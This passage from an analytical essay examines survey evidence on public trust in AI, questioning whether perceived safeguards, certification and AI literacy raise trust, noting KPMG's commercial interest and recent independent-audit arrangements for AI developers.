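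The strength of each link is given as a standardised coefficient. This is the number of standard deviations by which one measure differs when another differs by one standard deviation and the other measures are held fixed. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are.) In 2020 the coefficient between perceived safeguards and trust was 0.50. Suppose two Australians are equally familiar with AI and have the same views on its effects on jobs and society, but one scores a standard deviation higher on the belief that current rules make AI safe. That person's predicted trust in AI is half a standard deviation higher.

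| Predictor of trust | 2020 Australian survey | Five-country study | 17-country study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safeguards | 0.50 | 0.55 | combined with the next row |
| Safeguards and confidence in institutions, combined | – | – | 0.50 |
| Perceived benefits of AI | – | – | 0.37 |
| Belief that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates | 0.17 | 0.20 | – |
| Familiarity with AI, or knowledge of it | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
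| Belief that AI's impact is uncertain | −0.20 | −0.08 | – |
| Concern about risks | – | – | −0.14 |

Perceived safeguards were easily the strongest predictor in the first two models. The 17-country study combined them with confidence in institutions, so its figure of 0.50 doesn't measure how much safeguards matter by themselves. Part of that figure may come from general trust in government, which a law on AI might hardly affect.

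The smaller coefficients are less stable. Uncertainty about AI's impact came second in Australia but last in the five-country study.

Lockey and colleagues also found a coefficient of 0.44 between trust and acceptance of AI. Multiplying this by the coefficient of 0.50 between perceived safeguards and trust gives 0.22 for the link between safeguards and acceptance that runs through trust. So even if the model has the causal directions right, a large improvement in perceived safeguards would go with a fairly modest rise in acceptance.

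Only one predictor of trust in the 2020 model came from the survey's randomised comparison, so it is the only one we can confidently read as cause and effect. People who answered about AI in general were slightly more trusting than those who answered about a specific use. The coefficient was 0.03, the smallest in the model.

### Whether better regulation would raise trust

Lockey and colleagues treat the 0.50 as a reason to strengthen the law. For a new law to raise trust in this way, people would have to hear about it, conclude that it makes AI safer, and trust AI more as a result, but the models cover only the last of these steps.

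It is also uncertain whether believing in safeguards raises trust, because each model uses answers that people gave at a single moment. Trust may itself shape belief in safeguards. Someone who has used a navigation app for years without trouble may assume that somebody checks these systems, without knowing anything about the law. A third factor, such as a general tendency to think that institutions do their job, could also explain both the trust and the belief.

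People's perceptions of safeguards can also be wrong. The 17-country study acknowledged this problem, noting that people in India and China rated their safeguards highly although both countries score low on international rankings of governance. These rankings are an imperfect guide to how well a country regulates AI, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that perceived safeguards are a poor measure of actual ones.

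Changes over time give the recommendation little support. Between 2020 and 2022, trust in AI in general rose from 28% to 36% in the five countries surveyed both times, but perceptions of safeguards changed only in Germany.

Trust in AI then fell between 2022 and 2024 in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both years, and people became more worried about AI. Average belief in safeguards again stayed flat.

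This doesn't refute the models, because belief in safeguards could strongly affect trust without explaining changes that happened while that belief stayed the same. But trust rose and then fell without matching changes in perceived safeguards, so something else must have caused most of the rise and fall. Wider use of AI and the publicity around ChatGPT are plausible explanations for the fall, though the surveys can't separate their effects. The German exception doesn't settle the matter either, because it is only one country.

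The researchers say governments need to communicate regulation as well as strengthen it. This is sensible, because few people know of any law that applies to AI. But it again raises the question of whether the aim is to protect people or to make them feel protected. If belief in safeguards does drive trust, a government could raise trust with a weak law and a good publicity campaign.

The best argument for regulating AI is that it can prevent harm. A law that stops a biased system from rejecting qualified job applicants is worth having even if nobody trusts AI more afterwards.

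People may not need to trust AI more in order to use it. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues warned that low trust was likely to hold back uptake. In the later 47-country study, 66% of respondents used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it. At least 20% must therefore have been in both groups (66 + 54 − 100), so many people use AI despite their doubts. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this is because people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effect on society, and technical ability is what they need to get a task done.

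### What people say about assurance

The evidence for outside checks comes mainly from hypothetical questions. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues asked Australians whether they would be more willing to use an AI system under five conditions:

| "I would be more willing to use an AI system if..." | Agreed |
|---|---|
| an independent body regularly reviewed its ethics | 80% |
| the organisation using it had an AI ethics code of conduct | 78% |
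| an AI ethics board had reviewed it | 78% |
| it met national standards for explainability and transparency | 76% |
| it had an AI ethics certification | 71% |

In the 17-country study, 68% to 80% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to *trust* AI if a given assurance mechanism were in place, depending on the mechanism. Agreement was lower in the five-country study, at 57% to 66%.

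People evidently like the idea of assurance, but it is less clear that they want it to come from outside the organisation using AI. Independent review came top in 2020, but a code of conduct, which an organisation can write for itself, did better than national standards or certification. In the 17-country study, the most popular mechanism was monitoring a system's accuracy, which a company's own engineers could do.

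It is also hard to know what "more willing" means. Someone who would never give an AI system access to their medical records could agree with every statement and still refuse. Someone who uses AI every day could also agree, even if they would keep using it without the safeguards. Like the questions on regulation, these didn't mention any drawback or trade-off, so people had little reason to disagree. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

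Lockey and colleagues nevertheless concluded that organisations can "directly build trust" by adopting these mechanisms. That conclusion goes further than the 2020 question supports, because the question asked people to predict their own use of AI.

### Experiments on assurance

Researchers could show two similar groups the same AI system, tell only one group that it has passed an outside check, and compare how much each group trusts it. For a long time there were few such experiments. In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 conference paper that Curtis did not co-write, Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues examined 102 publications on what leads people to trust AI. Of these, 58 were empirical, and 47 of those were experimental. The experiments covered factors such as a system's accuracy, whether it explains itself and how human it seems.

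On governance, the review cites a national survey on whether people believe regulation is adequate, and conceptual work arguing that trust requires suitable controls. The survey is probably the researchers' own from 2020. If so, the review adds no separate evidence that governance raises trust.

Some of the experiments in the review are still useful for thinking about assurance. In one, teams playing a street game often ignored entirely accurate automated advice, even though the organisers had told them they needed it to progress. So people don't always trust a system when someone vouches for it. In another, a well-known study in which people asked to use a copy machine, others were more likely to agree if they were given a reason, even an empty one. A certificate might similarly raise trust whether or not there is a serious check behind it.

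Later studies tested certification more directly, with mixed results. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where more was at stake. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In Seal We Trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust but raised it among people who trusted the issuing institution.

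These results suggest that certification can raise trust, but probably by less than a company would expect from the 71% in the 2020 survey. They also suggest that it matters who issues the certificate, which fits the researchers' advice to work with institutions that people trust. Both studies measured reactions to a label on a screen, so neither shows how people would respond to a label they saw every day, or to news that a certified system had failed.

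### KPMG's interest in assurance

KPMG sells services that help organisations govern their AI systems and check that they work as intended. It therefore has a commercial interest in this recommendation and in the finding that most people would be more willing to use AI after an independent review.

The university researchers controlled the analysis, but they took advice from some of the same people throughout the series. James Mabbott, Richard Boele and Rita Fentener van Vlissingen, three of the five KPMG advisers on the 2020 survey, also advised on the 47-country study.

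The commercial interest is more likely to have affected the choice of questions than the analysis. Asking people about five kinds of assurance without mentioning the costs will produce results that favour assurance, however carefully the researchers analyse the answers. A question that included the price of certification would have been a better test, though less helpful to anyone selling it.

### Outside checks in late 2026

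Outside checks on AI developers have become more common since the surveys began. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Some companies have also voluntarily given evaluators access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), under which it can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. These arrangements resemble the independent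 reviews that 80% of Australians favoured more closely than a code of conduct does. But they apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, while the surveys were mostly about organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and employers.

### AI literacy

In the three surveys that Curtis co-wrote, the share of people reporting low understanding of AI was 61% in Australia in 2020, 60% in the five-country study and about half in the 17-country study. In the 47-country study, which came after ChatGPT's release, half still reported limited knowledge and 61% had no AI training.

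Lockey and colleagues checked these self-ratings by asking Australians which everyday technologies use AI. Most people knew that driverless cars and virtual assistants do, but between 53% and 73% didn't know this about ride-sharing apps, social media or product recommendations. Even people who used email filters and navigation apps didn't always realise that these involve AI, probably because they don't look or sound like thinking machines.

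Large majorities said they wanted to learn more about AI: 86% in 2020, 83% in the five-country study and 82% in the 17-country study. The 86% is everyone except the 14% who were "not at all interested", so it includes people with only a slight interest. It shows that few Australians would object to public education on AI, but not that most would sign up for a course.

The models only weakly support the idea that education would raise trust. The coefficients for familiarity or knowledge are all 0.12 or 0.13. In 2020, "familiarity" combined how well people felt they understood AI, whether they could recognise it, and whether they had used it. People who trust AI are more likely to use it, so part of this small link may exist because trust increases familiarity.

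Finland fits least well with the idea that AI literacy raises trust. Its free online course was the researchers' model for public education in 2020, and its people were well informed about AI in the 17-country study, yet only 16% of them trusted it. The researchers still recommended public education in 2023, but they qualified the advice because the Finnish result showed that understanding AI does not by itself lead people to trust it.

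Finland's results alone can't show that knowledge lowers trust, and Finns' unusually strong doubts about current safeguards may explain their answers better. A broader comparison in the 47-country study points the other way, since people in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies both to have had AI training (50% against 32%) and to trust AI (57% against 39%). But countries differ in so many ways that neither comparison is much evidence of how a course would affect the people who take it. Testing people before and after a course, alongside others still waiting for a place, would be far more informative.

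It isn't obvious that education should aim to raise trust. None of the researchers' three reasons for educating people about AI, such as better-informed views on regulation, requires trust to go up. Some people probably trust AI too much already. Gillespie and colleagues found that two in three employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. A good course might make these people more cautious, and surveys would then show lower trust even though the course had worked.

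Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take steps to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, have sufficient AI literacy. This duty is narrower than what the researchers proposed, because they also wanted schools and public courses to teach people who never use AI at work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on organisations with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage staff training, which would leave companies free to decide how much to provide.
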